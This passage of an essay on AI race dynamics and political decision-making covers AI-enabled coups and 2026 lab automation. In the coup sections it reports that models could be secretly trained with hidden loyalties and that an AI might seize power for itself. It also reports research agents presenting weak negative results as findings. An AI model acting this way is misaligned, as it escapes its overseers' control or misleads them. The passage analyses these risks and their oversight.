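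However, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Public information can also be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low.

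None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for a real race. The result about information still complicates AI policy. Laboratories can already see roughly where they stand from leaderboards, and in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. The companies want to inform the public, but their rivals can read the figures too. The model doesn't include a government that could use the same information to slow everyone down, so it can't show whether publication does more good than harm.

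### Allison's challenge

A more basic problem is that a state has no single mind to choose *s*. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) criticised the habit of explaining a government's actions as the choices of one rational person, which he called Model I. The racing teams are a clear example of Model I. Allison's case was October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade.

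Allison set out two alternatives. In Model II, a government's actions are the output of large organisations that follow established routines. Leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" these organisations. In Model III, policy results from bargaining between officials with different jobs and interests, and may be something none of them wanted.

Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a small, precise air strike on the missiles. The Air Force prepared a much larger attack, with as many as 500 sorties, and told him that it could not guarantee the success of a small one. Its planners had assumed that heavy bombing was necessary because the missiles were "mobile". A week later, civilian experts found that moving the missiles took six days. By then Kennedy had chosen the blockade, partly because his own Air Force had wrongly told him that a small strike would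 not work.

The American spy plane that found the missiles also flew ten days later than it might have. On 4 October a committee decided to send one over western Cuba, but the Air Force and the CIA argued about whose pilot should fly it, and the successful flight did not take place until 14 October.

Allison's most dramatic example is weaker, because he admitted that his account was partly speculative. He suspected that the Navy had disobeyed Kennedy's order to move the blockade line closer to Cuba. He later expanded the paper into a book. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought that the book's revised 1999 edition neither explained the crisis nor solved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Kennedy also got the blockade he asked for and avoided a war, so a leader who pays close attention can evidently achieve a lot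 through organisations he does not fully control.

AI laboratories also have routines, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains a good example for Model II. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

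There is no sign that anyone disobeyed. OpenAI's researchers had other experiments to run and used the chips for those. If a president ordered a pause on one dangerous model, researchers might likewise pause that model but do almost as much AI research as before.

### How the prediction changes

The race model can show why it matters who decides. Suppose skill and corner-cutting count equally (*μ* = 1) and nobody knows who is ahead. Suppose also that an American president, a company head and a researcher each get to choose, and that their counterparts in the other teams choose the same way.

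The president sees two teams, the United States and China (*n* = 2), and considers a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1). With these values, the formula gives a safety level of one half and a 50% chance of disaster.

The company head sees six teams (*n* = 6), five American and one Chinese, and minds a rival's success half as much as a disaster (*e* = 0.5). With these values, safety drops to a third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. He is less hostile than the president but takes more risk because he has more rivals.

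The researcher sees the same six teams but hardly cares which one wins, since she could work for the winner. With *e* = 0.1, the formula gives more than 1, so she chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

These numbers are invented, but in September 2026 the three groups did want different things. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump rejected new rules, while Amodei wanted regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, just as OpenAI was reporting faster research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down.

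Amodei's position fits the example well. The head of a company with many rivals has good reason to want rules that bind them all and little reason to slow down alone. Someone who looked only at Trump would not have expected the laboratories' pauses that summer, while someone who looked only at the researchers' open letter might have expected them to last longer.

Staff will not always be more cautious than leaders. A researcher whose wealth is in one company's shares cares a lot about who wins, and some researchers want to build AGI as soon as possible. Researchers' wishes also matter only to the extent that they can act on them, which depends on whether another employer would hire them and whether their government would let them leave.

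### "If we stop, a rival's leader will build it"

People often cite the AI race as a reason not to slow down. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument for companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, because a pause by one laboratory alone would mainly change who led. For states, the argument is that if the United States stops, Xi or another hostile leader will build advanced AI anyway. This argument depends on three premises, about the rival's capability, intent and control.

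The rival must be able to carry on without the side that stopped. If the leader stopped, a follower would lose much of the help it gets from copying and distillation. Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average, but China could take longer than that to pass today's frontier after an American halt, because its laboratories would have to find out for themselves what works, with far fewer chips for experiments. A short pause, however, gives up very little. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, which is about 7% of a seven-month lead.

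The rival must also still want the technology after the other side has stopped. Leaders who race mainly because they fear falling behind would have less reason to continue, but those who want AI for economic growth or military power would go on unless they came to fear losing control of the technology.

The argument's premise about control can hold even for a leader who controls very little. If companies in his country would build a frontier model anyway, he only has to let them. He needs the power to make them continue and do good work only if they would rather stop.

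Of the rival leaders in the table, only Xi comes close to meeting all three conditions. China has capable laboratories and companies that want better models, and his government has mostly let them proceed. Intent is the condition he meets least clearly, because he has warned about losing control of AI and has never publicly ordered a race to AGI. Even if Xi stopped China's laboratories, an American president would need a way to check that they had stopped.

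Putin and Kim want advanced AI, at least for some purposes, but lack the chips to build a frontier model. An American halt would hinder them, since both depend on models that others develop. The Gulf rulers need chips that Washington can withhold. The middle powers could perhaps build a frontier model together at great expense, but an American halt might remove their main reason to try.

The argument is more convincing when someone in Beijing makes it about the United States. American companies clearly have the capability and the intent, and Trump has said that he won't slow them down. Several of them are willing to continue, so it hardly matters whether he could force an unwilling one to.

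The argument is also convincing when applied to American companies. If OpenAI stopped tomorrow, Google and Anthropic could carry on with most of the same methods and some of the same people. But Congress could bind all American companies at once, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. In the domestic case, the argument is therefore a good reason to have common rules rather than none.

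### Could AI replace the staff?

So far, leaders have needed people both to build AI and to carry out their orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for people to carry out orders. Anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and many coups have failed because some refused. If AI systems could do these people's work, a very small group might be able to seize power.

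They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers, who might have put the law first, with AI systems trained to obey him personally. Someone inside a laboratory could secretly train a model to serve him, and if that model helped build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them. Or the few people who run a leading project could keep its best models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

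The second and third routes are at least as open to a company head as to a president. A leader who worries only about foreign rivals might therefore miss a threat from the people who supply his AI. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers take precautions such as training models to refuse to help with coups, letting outsiders check for hidden loyalties and giving several groups access to the strongest systems.

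A leader who replaces staff with AI has to trust the AI. He cannot tell from a model's weights whether it will obey him, so he must rely on the people who trained and tested it. He then depends on fewer people, but each has more power over him. Putin would take a similar risk if he let a model built on a Chinese one run his security services. An AI able to seize a country for its owner might also be able to keep it for itself, and by then the owner might have dismissed the people who could have stopped it.

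A state also needs people to guard buildings, arrest opponents and repair its machines, and software can't do these jobs without large numbers of reliable robots. A leader can't replace everyone overnight, and during the changeover the people losing their jobs can still refuse to cooperate, leak the plan or resign.

Exclusive access may not last long, since in recent years rivals have usually matched a new model within months. But a few months could be enough for a coup, and the lead might grow if AI sped up the leading laboratory's research. So the argument depends a good deal on how much of that research AI can do.

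### What AI did in the laboratories in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. It grades its research and development on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which the company calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work reached AL5. The company compiled the figures from Slack messages and other internal documents, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

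OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

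OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Staff say that agents are now very good at solving these problems. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. This may be especially relevant to the leaders in this comparison, because finding out why an experiment failed is a large part of the tacit knowledge that a new laboratory lacks. But OpenAI's agents can look at its code and past runs, and a new laboratory would have much less of both for agents to learn from.

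*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI still needs experienced researchers. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions from two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for GPUs and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would for the conference.

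The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had understood the questions and proposed ideas much like the authors' own. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

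Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was probably not limited to one model. But the result may not hold for long, since OpenAI released Astra only weeks after the researchers published. They plan to run more tests with newer models.

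The companies' figures and this study are compatible. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people choose the problem, decide which results to believe and then hand out tasks. Kirgis and colleagues left those decisions to the agents, which failed at them. On this evidence, a leader could soon manage with fewer engineers but would still need senior researchers who can tell a good idea from a bad one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "20XX?" as the date when agents might be able to build and train the models on their own.

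Even partial automation could weaken the staff's power to refuse. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Each week, the company's software for catching misbehaving agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious cases. In a laboratory with a less scrupulous head, an order that once had to pass through hundreds of engineers could go to agents instead, and hardly anyone would see it.

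The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which people still direct the research but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A ruler would find 100 people much easier to pay, watch or threaten, and they would be too few to protest on the scale of the letter with 1,100 signatures. But each of them would be harder to replace. If the ruler frightened them as Kamel frightened Obeidi, they might promise him an impossible date, and he would have nobody else to ask whether the AI's own estimate was more accurate.
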